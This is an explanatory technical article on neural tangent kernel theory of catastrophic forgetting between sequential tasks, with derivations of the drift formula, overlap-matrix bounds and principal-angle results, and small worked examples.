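# Neural tangent kernel analyses of forgetting between sequential tasks, and where they fail for finite-width networks

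## What is forgetting between tasks, and what does it mean for a network to train like a linear model?

Neural tangent kernel analyses of forgetting aim to calculate how much performance a neural network will lose on one task when it goes on to train on another. This is possible because very wide networks train almost like linear models, and for a linear model the effect of further training has a formula. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, set out the theory for a single task, and from 2020 onwards other researchers extended it to tasks in sequence. The networks people use in practice have finite width, and experiments have given conflicting results about how well the formula describes them.

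### Forgetting and how to measure it

Continual learning means training one network on a sequence of tasks without free access to the data of earlier ones. The main obstacle is forgetting, the loss of performance on an earlier task caused by training on later ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) gives the usual explanation, that training on a new task adjusts the network's parameters (its weights and biases) to suit that task, which probably moves them away from the values that suited the old one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that these many small adjustments need not mostly cancel out, contrary to what some researchers had hoped in the 1980s. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts how a network in their experiment that had mastered the 17 "one's" addition facts fell from 100%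 to 20% correct on them within five trials of learning the "two's", and to zero within 15. Limited capacity is not the cause, since the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved.

A network trains on task A and then on task B. Its output on input x with parameters θ is f(x; θ), and its parameters are θ_A after training on A and θ_B after further training on B. Researchers measure forgetting of A in three ways.

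Most experiments report the drop in accuracy on A. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) subtracts the network's final accuracy on each earlier task from the best accuracy it ever reached on that task, then averages over tasks. This measure understates forgetting in a network that never learned A properly, because it has little accuracy to lose. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the relative drop, which treats a fall from 90% to 60% and a fall from 45% to 30% as equally bad. The plain drop is twice as large for the first.

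The rise in the loss on task A is the natural measure of forgetting when the theory is stated in terms of losses, and Graldi and colleagues switch to it when they compare networks with infinite-width calculations.

Kernel theory most directly predicts the prediction drift, the change in the network's outputs on A's inputs while it trains on B:

Δ(x) = f(x; θ_B) − f(x; θ_A), for x in task A.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) defines catastrophic forgetting as this drift squared and summed over task A's test inputs. The definition doesn't use the true labels, so it counts any change, including improvements.

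A line of algebra connects drift to loss. Let r(x) = y(x) − f(x; θ_A) be the residual on A at the end of its training, that is, the target minus the current prediction. Training on B turns the residual into r − Δ, so the squared error on A rises by

Σ (r − Δ)² − Σ r² = Σ Δ² − 2 Σ r Δ.

If the network fitted A exactly, r is zero and the rise in squared error equals the squared drift. Otherwise the cross term matters, and it can have either sign. Suppose the target is 1, the network outputs 0.8 after task A, and training on B moves the output to 1. The squared drift is 0.04, but the squared error has fallen by 0.04. Squared drift is therefore a reliable measure of the rise in squared error on training inputs that the network fits perfectly, but a less reliable one on test inputs, where some residual nearly always remains.

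Accuracy tracks drift even more loosely. If the targets are +1 and −1 and the sign of the output determines the predicted class, an example with target +1 is still classified correctly when its output drifts from 1 to 0.1, but is misclassified when its output drifts from 1 to −0.1, although the squared drifts (0.81 and 1.21) are not far apart. Zero drift always means no forgetting by any of the three measures.

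### Heads and benchmarks

How badly a network forgets also depends on its output layer, or head. Tasks can share one head, or each can have its own on top of common hidden layers, in which case the network must be told at test time which task an input belongs to. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, measured the difference on Split MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits in MNIST into five tasks of two digits each. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 units on the tasks in order, with no protection against forgetting. Average final accuracy over all tasks was 87% with separate heads and 59% with a single shared pair of outputs, where guessing gives 50%. When the network had to identify the digit out of all ten, accuracy was 20%, which is what a network would get if it recognised the last two digits perfectly and no others.

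Four other benchmarks recur in this literature:

- Permuted MNIST asks for all ten digits in every task, but each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed random order.
- Rotated MNIST also keeps the ten digits and turns the images by a different angle in each task.
- Split-CIFAR divides the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes, among the tasks.
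- Split-TinyImageNet does the same with a cut-down version of the large ImageNet photograph collection.

### What one gradient step does to another input

Consider a network with a single output and a squared-error loss ½(y_b − f(b; θ))² on one training input b. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the loss. Writing ∇f(b) for the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, r_b for the residual at b and η for the learning rate, the step is

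θ → θ + η r_b ∇f(b).

What happens to the output at a different input a? To first order, the change is the gradient at a times the movement of the parameters:

change in f(a) ≈ ∇f(a) · η r_b ∇f(b) = η K(a, b) r_b, where K(a, b) = ∇f(a) · ∇f(b).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the network's outputs on a and b depend on the same parameters in the same direction. It is zero when their gradients are orthogonal, in which case a small step on b leaves the output on a unchanged to first order. If a belongs to task A and b to task B, the formula describes how one small step on task B interferes with the network's output on task A. The kernel values for all such pairs form the cross-task kernel K_AB. For a network with several outputs, each pair of inputs has a small matrix of kernel values, with one entry for each pair of outputs.

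A toy network shows how accurate the approximation is for a small step and why it gets worse for a larger one. The network f(x) = v · relu(w x) has one hidden unit and two parameters, where relu leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. It starts at v = w = 1 and trains on the input b = 2 with target 3. Its output there is 2, so the residual is 1. For the input a = 1, the kernel K(1, 2) is 4. With η = 0.01, the predicted rise in f(1) after one step is 0.04 and the actual rise is 0.0404. With η = 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.4 and the actual rise is 0.44. The larger step moves both parameters to 1.2, which raises K(1, 2) from 4 to 5.76 because the kernel depends on the parameters.

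### The linearised network

Add up the steps over a whole training set, with inputs X and targets y, and let the step size shrink to zero. The result is gradient flow, an idealised continuous form of gradient descent. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, write the motion of the outputs in a form that, with squared error and the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time, becomes

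df_t(x)/dt = K_t(x, X) r_t, with r_t = y − f_t(X).

Here K_t(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and every training input at time t. The equation is exact for any differentiable network, but it generally cannot be solved by hand because K_t changes as the parameters change.

The linearised network removes that difficulty. It is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters around a chosen point θ_0:

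f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0).

This model is linear in the parameters, though not in the input x, for which it can still be a complicated curved function. Its gradients never change, so its kernel stays at the value K it had at θ_0. The equation for the training residual is then r_t' = −K r_t, with K now the square matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, and the solution is r_t = exp(−K t) r_0. Feeding this back in and integrating gives the output at any input whatever:

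f_t(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−K t)) r_0.

If K is invertible, the exponential vanishes as t grows, and the network's output at x converges to f_0(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ r_0. The second term is kernel regression on the initial residual.

Two features of the solution matter for forgetting. The part of the residual along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ decays as exp(−λt), so the network learns directions with large eigenvalues first and may learn those with small eigenvalues very slowly. The linearised network also ends at the parameter setting closest to where it started, among all those that fit the data. Its parameters therefore move no further than the new task requires, but they can still move in directions that an old task depends on.

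### The infinite-width limit

The linearised version of an ordinary network describes it well only near θ_0. Jacot and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks this restriction disappears as the width m, the number of units in each hidden layer, goes to infinity. Their network divides the input to each layer by the square root of the previous layer's width and draws its initial weights from a standard normal distribution. At the start of training, the kernel of a finite network is random because the weights are, but they proved that as m grows it converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that in the same limit the kernel stays constant throughout training. This second result assumes a smooth nonlinearity, which formally excludes ReLU, although they suspect that the assumption is only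 a convenience. It also requires the total size of the training signal to stay bounded, as it does with squared error.

Widening the toy network shows why this happens. With m hidden units, the network is f(x) = (1/√m) Σ v_i relu(w_i x). Suppose every w_i starts at 1, half of the v_i start at 1, and the other half start at −1. The output then starts at zero, and K(1, 2) is again 4 at any width. One gradient step with η = 0.1 on the input 2 with target 1 moves each parameter by only 0.2/√m, but it raises the output at the input 1 by 0.4 at any width. The step multiplies the kernel by 1 + 0.04/m, so with 100 units K(1, 2) goes from 4 to 4.0016. In a wide network, many small parameter changes add up to a change in the output that doesn't shrink with width, while the gradients barely change.

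Lee and colleagues strengthened the result by letting all hidden layers widen together and by covering ordinary gradient descent, with a learning rate below an explicit threshold, as well as gradient flow. Under squared error, the gap between the network and its linearised version then shrinks to zero as m grows, at a known rate and uniformly over training. The theorem assumes a fixed dataset as the width increases, so a network wide enough to stay close to its linearised version on 100 examples may not be wide enough to do so on 50,000.

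These theorems concern a single training run. Doan and colleagues extend the linear description to a sequence of tasks, where training on each new task changes the network's outputs by the gradient at initialisation times the change in parameters during that task. The same kernel, fixed before the network has seen any data, therefore governs learning on task A, learning on task B and the interference between them.

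Karakida and Akaho (2021) show in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* that an infinitely wide network with separate heads does not forget, a consequence earlier work had left implicit. At infinite width, the gradients of two different outputs are orthogonal, even for the same input. The heads share their hidden layers, but their own weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, so the products that make up the kernel between two heads average to zero. Training one head therefore doesn't change another head's output. Any forgetting seen in experiments with separate heads must come from something the infinite-width limit leaves out.

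A network trains in the lazy regime when its kernel stays almost constant, so that the linearised network describes the real one throughout training. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the hidden representations change substantially, and so does the kernel. Great width can make training lazy, but it is not necessary. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that multiplying the output of almost any model by a large enough constant makes its training lazy, provided the output starts near zero. Width is also not sufficient, because under some rules for scaling weights and learning rates with width, even an infinitely wide network learns features.

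## How does the kernel predict what learning a second task does to the first?

One gradient step on an input b changes the output at another input a by about η K(a, b) r_b. If the network behaves like its linearised version, the effects of all the steps on task B add up to a formula for the drift on task A:

Δ = K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B.

Here Δ lists the output changes on A's inputs, r_B is the residual on task B when training on B begins, K_BB holds the kernel values among B's inputs, and I is the identity matrix. λ sets the strength of a penalty on moving the parameters and can be zero.

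### Deriving the formula

*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) gives a short derivation, though it defines the residual with the opposite sign, so its version starts with a minus. The derivation linearises the network at θ_A, the parameters after training on A. The rows of the matrix J_A are the gradients of the output at A's inputs, and the rows of J_B are the gradients at B's inputs. If the parameters then move by δ, the outputs on A change by J_A δ and the outputs on B by J_B δ. Since the kernel is an inner product of gradients, K_AB = J_A J_Bᵀ and K_BB = J_B J_Bᵀ.

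Training on B is now a least-squares problem. The residual after the move is r_B − J_B δ, and training minimises

½ ‖r_B − J_B δ‖² + (λ/2) ‖δ‖².

The first term is the error left on B. The second grows with the distance from θ_A, so a larger λ leaves more error on B and keeps the parameters closer to the values that suited A. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives

(J_BᵀJ_B + λI) δ = J_Bᵀ r_B.

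The matrix on the left has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it far too large to invert for most networks. There is a way round this. Both J_Bᵀ(J_B J_Bᵀ + λI) and (J_BᵀJ_B + λI)J_Bᵀ multiply out to J_BᵀJ_B J_Bᵀ + λJ_Bᵀ, so they are equal, and the solution can take the form

δ = J_Bᵀ (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B.

The matrix to invert now has only one row per training example in B, or one per example-output pair if the network has several outputs. Multiplying the parameter change δ by J_A gives the change in the network's outputs on A. Since J_A J_Bᵀ is K_AB, the result is the formula for Δ.

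With no penalty, the formula is the kernel regression solution for a single task, with θ_A in place of the initial parameters. This requires K_BB to be invertible; if it isn't, a pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions in which K_BB is zero, replaces the inverse. A positive λ always makes the matrix invertible, which is why *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) includes it. The penalty pulls the parameters towards θ_A, not towards zero as ordinary weight decay does.

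The single-task solution also gives the drift partway through training on B. Without a penalty, after time t, it is

Δ_t = K_AB K_BB⁻¹ (I − exp(−K_BB t)) r_B.

The residual's component along each eigenvector of K_BB contributes separately to the drift, and components with larger eigenvalues contribute sooner. These contributions can have opposite signs, so an output on A may move away from its old value early in training on B and come back later.

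The derivation assumes squared error, training on B until the loss stops falling, and a network that is linear in its trained parameters. This last assumption holds exactly if training changes only a linear output layer on top of frozen features. Otherwise the formula is an approximation near θ_A, though Hidekel and Raviv report that in small networks the predicted drift pointed in almost the same direction as the real drift. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no such closed-form solution.

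### What each factor does

If the network already predicts B perfectly after training on A, the residual r_B is zero and so is the drift, however similar the two tasks' inputs are. B's labels enter the formula only through r_B, so the same images with different labels can cause quite different amounts of forgetting.

The residual also explains why a shared head does so badly. Suppose the targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. An example of a new class then trains the old-class outputs towards zero. Outputs don't interact at infinite width, so the formula applies to each one separately, with its own column of residuals. If an old-class output is positive on B's inputs, its residual there is negative. Where the kernel between A's and B's inputs is positive, training on B tends to lower that output on A's inputs too, making the network less likely to predict the old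 class.

The inverse (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ sets how much of each B gradient is added to the parameters, accounting for overlap among B's examples. If B contains the same example twice and λ = 0, each copy gets half the weight, and the drift is the same as from one copy. Along an eigenvector of K_BB with eigenvalue μ, the inverse divides the residual's component by μ + λ. When μ is small, the gradients in that combination of examples nearly cancel, so the parameters have to move a long way to fit it. Label noise tends to have large components along these eigenvectors. A penalty λ > 0 limits the movement, but the network then learns only a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of that part of the residual.

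K_AB then carries the change over to A. If every entry is zero, nothing that happens on B affects A.

The formula doesn't include A's labels or K_AA, the kernel among A's inputs. Training on A affects the drift only through θ_A, which determines the current outputs on B. The inputs in Δ don't have to be training inputs, so the formula also gives the drift on A's test set.

Every quantity in the prediction is available before the first gradient step on B. The rows of J_B are gradients at B's inputs, evaluated at θ_A, and the residual is the difference between B's labels and the network's outputs at θ_A. Computing the drift therefore requires B's inputs and labels, plus some saved inputs from A. Hidekel and Raviv measure the kernel at θ_A, whereas Bennani and colleagues and Doan and colleagues use the kernel at initialisation. The two kernels are the same at infinite width but can differ in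 a finite-width network.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose task A has one input, a, and task B has one input, b. The gradients of the network's output at a and b both have length 1, and their inner product is c, so K(a, a) = K(b, b) = 1 and K(a, b) = c. The network initially outputs zero at both inputs, and training uses no penalty.

Task A has target 1 at a. Fitting it moves the parameters by exactly the gradient at a, which raises f(a) to 1 and, as a side effect, f(b) to c. If task B then has target y at b, the residual is y − c, and the drift at a is

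Δ = c (y − c).

When c = 0.5 and the target at b is 1, the residual is 0.5 and f(a) drifts by +0.25, ending at 1.25. If the target at b is −1 instead, the residual is −1.5 and f(a) drifts by −0.75, ending at 0.25.

Because the network had fitted A exactly, its squared error on A rises by the squared drift, which is 0.0625 when the target at b is 1 and 0.5625 when it is −1. With target 1, both tasks have the same target, but the error on A still rises because nothing in the training on B holds f(a) in place. Only a target of 0.5 at b, which the network already outputs there, would leave f(a) unchanged. With target −1, f(a) is still positive, so a classifier that uses the sign of the output would still get a right.

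Setting λ = 1 halves the drift in the second case, to −0.375. It also halves the learning, so f(b) starts at 0.5 and stops at −0.25 instead of reaching −1.

### Several tasks in a row

Bennani and colleagues extend the formula to any number of tasks. Number the tasks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let f_k be the trained network after task k, with inputs X_k and targets y_k. Then

f_k(x) = f_{k−1}(x) + K(x, X_k) (K(X_k, X_k) + λI)⁻¹ r_k, with r_k = y_k − f_{k−1}(X_k).

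In a linearised network, the loss on each new task is quadratic in the parameters, with a penalty centred on the parameters learned by the end of the previous task. This loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it if the learning rate is below one over the largest eigenvalue of K(X_k, X_k) + λI. By induction, the network after many tasks is therefore a sum of kernel regressions, one per task, each fitted to the residual left by the earlier ones.

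The total drift on task A is the sum of the terms K(X_A, X_k)(K(X_k, X_k) + λI)⁻¹ r_k over all later tasks k. These terms are vectors with positive and negative entries, so they can cancel. Doan and colleagues note that the total drift can be zero either because no later task moved A's outputs or because one task moved them and another moved them back.

A later task can undo earlier drift because its residual is the difference between its targets and the network's current outputs. If task B has shifted an output that task C also trains, C's residual includes that shift, and fitting C corrects it. In the example with target −1 at b, f(a) was 0.25 after task B. Suppose a third task asks for 1 at a again. The residual is 0.75, and training brings f(a) back to 1, but it also shifts f(b) from −1 to −0.625. A fourth task that returns to b has a residual of −0.375 and lowers f(a) by only 0.1875.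 Each further round trip causes a quarter as much drift as the one before, so with continued alternation the outputs converge to 1 at a and −1 at b, the same result as training on both tasks together.

A later task can repair forgetting of task A without containing any of A's examples, as long as its gradients overlap with A's and its residuals have the right signs. If the signs are wrong, it makes the forgetting worse.

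### Comparison with training on all the data at once

Karakida and Akaho rewrite the recursion in a form that makes this comparison easy. They set λ to zero and drop the network's initial output, which averages to zero over random initialisations. After tasks A and B, the output is then a weighted sum of kernel values,

f(x) = K(x, X_A) α_A + K(x, X_B) α_B,

with one weight for each training example. Training on both tasks at once gives an output of the same form. The difference lies in the equations that fix the weights. In sequential training they are

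K_AA α_A = y_A
K_BA α_A + K_BB α_B = y_B,

where K_BA is the transpose of K_AB. In joint training they are

K_AA α_A + K_AB α_B = y_A
K_BA α_A + K_BB α_B = y_B.

Joint training uses the full kernel matrix over both datasets, while sequential training replaces the K_AB block with zeros, which makes the matrix block-triangular. The weights α_A are therefore fixed without accounting for what training on B will add to A's outputs. Solving the second row for α_B gives K_BB⁻¹ r_B, and the term missing from the first row, K_AB α_B, is the drift in A's outputs.

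For the two inputs with c = 0.5 and targets 1 and −1, the sequential weights are 1 and −1.5, which give outputs of 0.25 at a and −1 at b. The joint weights are 2 and −2, which fit both targets exactly. They are larger because each input's weight must also offset the other input's effect on its output.

With more tasks, every block above the diagonal is zero. Each task's weights depend on the tasks before it but not on those after it, so the order of the tasks affects the result. If the network in the example learns b first and a second, f(a) ends exactly at its target and f(b) ends at −0.25. If A and B give the same input different labels, joint training has no solution because no set of weights fits both, but sequential training still has one, and the network ends with B's label.

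Karakida and Akaho describe sequential training as an approximation to kernel regression on all the data. The usual modifications, such as a ridge penalty, change the diagonal of the kernel matrix, whereas this approximation sets every entry above the diagonal to zero. They remark that the generalisation error of such a model seemed not to have been studied before.

### The overlap matrix and its bound

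The entries of K_AB mix together how strongly each task's outputs respond to the parameters and whether the two tasks depend on the same parameters. Doan and colleagues separate the two with a singular value decomposition, which splits the gradient matrix of each task into three factors:

J_A = U_A Σ_A V_Aᵀ and J_B = U_B Σ_B V_Bᵀ.

The columns of V_A are perpendicular directions in parameter space, the principal gradient directions of task A. The diagonal entries of Σ_A, the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, measure how strongly A's outputs respond to a movement along each direction. The columns of U_A are the corresponding patterns of change across A's examples. Substituting both decompositions into the two-task formula gives

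Δ = U_A Σ_A O M r_B, with O = V_AᵀV_B and M = Σ_B (Σ_B² + λI)⁻¹ U_Bᵀ.

The vector M r_B lists how far training on B moves the parameters along each of B's principal directions, so its length is the total distance they move. The overlap matrix O re-expresses that movement in A's principal directions and drops any part perpendicular to all of them. Σ_A then multiplies each component by the strength of A's response in that direction, and U_A maps the result onto A's examples without changing its length.

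The singular values of O are the cosines of the principal angles between the two tasks. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in the span of A's gradients and a direction in the span of B's. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. An angle of 0° means that the tasks share a direction. If all the angles are 90°, O is zero and learning B cannot disturb A.

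Replacing each matrix by its largest singular value gives a bound. For one later task, with θ_1 the smallest principal angle, it is

‖Δ‖² ≤ σ_1² · cos²θ_1 · ‖M r_B‖².

In words, the squared drift is at most the product of the squares of A's strongest response, the cosine of the smallest angle, and the distance the parameters move. The bound is exact in the two-input example, where σ_1 is 1 and the cosine is 0.5. When the target at b is −1, the parameters move a distance of 1.5, so the squared drift is 0.5625.

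With more than one direction per task, the bound can be very loose because it ignores which directions overlap. Suppose task A has two inputs, whose gradients have length 1 along one parameter axis and length 0.1 along a second. Task B has a single input with a gradient of length 1 along the second axis and a residual of 1. B's only direction is also one of A's, so the cosine is 1. Since σ_1 is also 1, the bound allows a squared drift of 1. The actual drift is zero on A's first input and 0.1 on its second, for a squared drift of 0.01. The bound is too large because it combines A's strongest response with an overlap that involves only A's weakest.

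The bound also ignores every angle except the smallest, so two tasks that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular get the same cosine as two tasks that share every direction. If the two tasks together have more independent gradients than the network has parameters, their spans must share a direction, and the cosine is 1 whatever the data. The bound is therefore useful mainly for guaranteeing that nearly perpendicular tasks interfere little, and is a poor way to rank pairs of tasks that overlap. It contains only the square of the drift, so it doesn't give the drift's sign.

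For several later tasks, Doan and colleagues add up one such term per task. Their proof has a gap here because it replaces the square of a sum with the sum of the squares, which is not valid in general. If tasks B and C each raise the output at one A input by 1, the total drift is 2 and the squared drift is 4, but the two squares add up to only 2. The forgetting term in the generalisation bound of Bennani and colleagues uses the same step. Multiplying the sum by the number of later tasks repairs the inequality but makes it looser still. The gap does not affect the exact expression for the drift, which involves no bounds.

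Their experiments on Rotated MNIST support the qualitative claim. Accuracy on the first task fell less when the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix between the first and fifteenth tasks was smaller.

### Why drift tends to concentrate in a few directions

Hidekel and Raviv start from the same expression but keep the direction of the drift. They ask which patterns of change task B can produce across the outputs on task A.

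Since Δ = J_A δ, the drift is always a combination of the columns of J_A, so it lies in the range of K_AA. If K_AA is invertible, its range includes every possible pattern of outputs. The restriction matters only when some eigenvalues of K_AA are zero or close to it.

The stronger claim is about size. The eigenvectors of K_AA are the columns u_i of U_A, and its eigenvalues are the squares σ_i². The component of the drift along u_i is

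u_i · Δ = σ_i (v_i · δ),

where v_i is the matching principal direction in parameter space. The drift along an eigenvector is thus A's response in that direction multiplied by how far training on B moves the parameters along it.

The drift concentrates in the top eigenvectors if the singular values σ_i fall off quickly, as they usually do in neural networks, and the movement δ does not lie mostly along directions in which A has little effect. The example with gradients of length 1 and 0.1 breaks the second condition, so all of its drift falls on the weaker eigenvector. Concentration is therefore a tendency that has to be checked for each pair of tasks. On Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, Hidekel and Raviv found that between one and six eigenvectors carried 50–90% of the squared drift.

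A quickly decaying spectrum might produce this concentration for any task B. To test that, they kept the kernel matrices from Split MNIST but replaced the true residual on B with a random vector of the same length. They measured concentration by the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of eigenvectors that share the squared drift. The ratio is 1 if a single eigenvector holds all of it and 500 if the drift is spread evenly over the 500 outputs in this experiment. The ratio was 1.6 for the real drift, with 78% of its square in one eigenvector, and 123 for the drift from the random residual. The ratio for the eigenvalues of K_AA was 16.5.

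Hidekel and Raviv conclude that the match between the particular tasks explains the concentration, and that the decay of the spectrum doesn't. The control clearly supports the conclusion about the spectrum. The conclusion about the tasks is less certain, because a random residual differs from a real one in its relation to B's own kernel as well as to A. A random residual spreads over all the eigenvectors of K_BB, and the inverse of K_BB magnifies the components with tiny eigenvalues into large, scattered parameter movements. The real residual lies mostly along a few eigenvectors. When a network fits B exactly, the change in its outputs on B equals r_B, and Hidekel and Raviv found that this change had a participation ratio of 2.2 among the eigenvectors of K_BB. Much of the concentration may therefore come from B having labels that its own kernel fits easily, which would be true of most natural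 tasks, whatever task came before.

The number of vulnerable directions also grows with the number of outputs. If only a linear output layer trains on frozen features, with squared error, K_AA has one identical block per output, containing the inner products between the features of A's inputs, so every eigenvalue occurs once per output. Hidekel and Raviv found that a single block had an effective rank, measured by participation ratio, between 2.1 and 3.1 on three sets of image features. They conclude that a network with ten outputs has roughly 10 to 50 vulnerable directions and that one with 100 outputs has at least 100. Cross-entropy couples the outputs, so the count is only a rule of thumb under that loss.

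## Which pairs of tasks interfere most?

Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting increases as two tasks align, meaning that the angle between the tasks' gradients shrinks. The drift formula only partly supports this, because drift depends on both the kernel between the tasks and the residual r_B, and changing the kernel usually changes the residual too. Tasks have similar inputs when the kernel between them is large, so training on B can change the network's outputs on A. They have similar targets when what the network learned on A is also right for B, so training on B changes little.

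### Varying the overlap with two inputs

The example with one input per task shows both. If the target is 1 at a and y at b, the drift at a is c(y − c), where c is the inner product of the two gradients. The first c is the input similarity, and the c inside the bracket is the output at b after training on A.

| c | Drift at a when the target at b is 1 | Drift at a when the target at b is −1 |
|---|---|---|
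| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.19 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.75 | +0.19 | −1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

With agreeing targets, the drift is c(1 − c), which rises until c = 0.5 and then falls back to zero at c = 1, because past the midpoint the network has already learned most of B from training on A. With opposed targets, the size of the drift is c(1 + c), which keeps rising with c. At c = 1 the network can't distinguish the two inputs, so training on B replaces A's label with B's.

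The claim that more alignment causes more forgetting holds for opposed targets at every c, but for agreeing targets only up to c = 0.5. In this example, forgetting equals the bound behind the claim, c²(y − c)², where (y − c)² is the squared distance the parameters move. The mistake is to treat that distance as fixed while c grows, although Doan and colleagues do list the residual among the causes of forgetting. They found that more overlap went with more forgetting on Rotated MNIST, possibly because their task pairs were in the range where forgetting rises with c.

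Whether a target at b agrees with task A depends on how training on A changes the output at b through the kernel. If c is −0.5, training on A lowers that output to −0.5, so a target of −1 agrees.

### The angle between two tasks

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out the general version for linear models. Their results also apply to linearised networks, with gradients in place of inputs. They train on each task to zero loss with no penalty, starting from the solution to the previous task. They measure forgetting as the squared error on the training data, averaged over the tasks seen so far. They assume that no task's data matrix has a singular value above 1 and that a single parameter vector w*, of length at most 1, fits every task exactly.

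Let e be the difference between the current parameters and w*. Under the second assumption, fitting a task removes the part of e that lies in the span of that task's gradients and leaves the rest unchanged. After task A, e is therefore perpendicular to all of A's gradients. Training on B removes another part of e, and what remains may again have a component in the span of A's gradients, which is the forgetting.

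If B's gradients are all perpendicular to A's, removing B's part of e brings nothing back. If they span the same directions as A's, there is nothing left to remove. Evron and colleagues prove that these are the only safe cases: two tasks cause no forgetting, whatever their labels, exactly when every principal angle between them is 0° or 90°. In between, forgetting after one pass through both tasks is at most

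½ · cos²θ · (1 − cos²θ),

taken at whichever non-zero principal angle θ makes it largest. The expression peaks at 45°, where it equals 1/8. Some choice of labels reaches the bound if A's non-zero singular values are all 1.

For two tasks without a penalty, this analysis and that of Doan and colleagues start from the same exact expression, apart from the factor ½, but they bound it differently. Evron and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task B that contains A's only example plus one unrelated example. Learning B can't cause forgetting of A, because B includes A's example. However, the smallest angle between the two tasks is 0°, and the bound from the overlap matrix still permits forgetting of 1/4.

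An angle of 45° corresponds to c ≈ 0.71, whereas the drift with agreeing targets peaked at c = 0.5. The peaks differ because Evron and colleagues allow the worst labels that a w* of length 1 can produce. With one input per task and gradients a and b, the residual on B is the inner product of w* with b − ca. That vector has length sin θ, so the residual is at most sin θ and the drift at most cos θ sin θ, which peaks at 45°. Agreeing targets of 1 leave a residual of only 1 − c, which is smaller and falls off faster as c increases.

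The assumptions exclude the drift of 2 that opposed targets cause at c = 1. The shortest parameter vector that outputs 1 at a and −1 at b has length √(2/(1 − c)), which is 2 when c = 0.5 and about 14 when c = 0.99. At c = 1 no such vector exists. Capping the length of w* therefore forces very similar inputs to have similar targets, so the finding that nearly identical tasks interfere little is about tasks with similar inputs and compatible labels. Evron and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a joint solution for very wide networks, and some solution does exist. But the bound grows with the square of the solution's length, so it guarantees little if that solution has to be very long.

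Experiments on trained networks had already suggested that tasks of intermediate similarity interfere most. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), the second task's training set mixed data from the first task and a dissimilar task in varying proportions, and forgetting was worst at intermediate mixtures. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) varied the similarity of the features and of the output weights separately, and found that with one held fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate value of the other.

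### Repeating the tasks, or never returning to them

When training alternates between A and B, the most harmful angle between them shrinks as the rounds accumulate. After k task presentations (k/2 rounds of A then B), the bound becomes ½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) (1 − cos²θ), which is largest when sin²θ = 1/k. The worst angle is 45° after one round, about 18° after five, and about 6° after fifty. After many rounds, nearly aligned tasks are therefore the worst case, because recovery is slow rather than because the damage is heavy. In the two-input example, each round trip multiplies the drift by c², which is 0.25 when c = 0.5 and 0.98 when c = 0.99.

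The worst case over all angles shrinks with the number of rounds, roughly as 1/(2e(k − 1)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. At k = 10 it is about 0.019. It shrinks even though the parameters can approach w* arbitrarily slowly. When the angle is tiny, the vector from w* to the parameters can stay long for many rounds, but it is then almost perpendicular to both tasks' gradients, so it causes little error on either task.

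For a fixed cycle of T ≥ 3 tasks, Evron and colleagues show that after k task presentations, covering more than T cycles, worst-case forgetting is at most the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k), where d is the number of parameters and r the largest rank of any task's data. They also show that it can be as large as T²/(24ek). If each task is instead drawn at random, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r̄)/k, where r̄ is the average rank, however many tasks there are. The bounds that contain d are of little use for a wide network, which has far more parameters than examples. The remaining bound, T²/√k, is informative only once k exceeds T⁴, because forgetting can't exceed 1 in this set-up. For five tasks, that takes 625 presentations, or 125 cycles.

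If the sequence never returns to a task, no such guarantee exists. Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which average forgetting comes arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1. Each task differs from the previous one by a very small angle, so each projection barely shortens e but turns it slightly. After enough turns, e points in a direction that the first task's gradients cover completely. The last task is by then nearly perpendicular to the first, so the two alone would hardly interfere, and the forgetting comes from the tasks in between. An analysis of task pairs can miss this entirely, because neighbouring tasks appear to interfere very little, and so do the first and last tasks.

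### Dissimilar tasks need spare parameters

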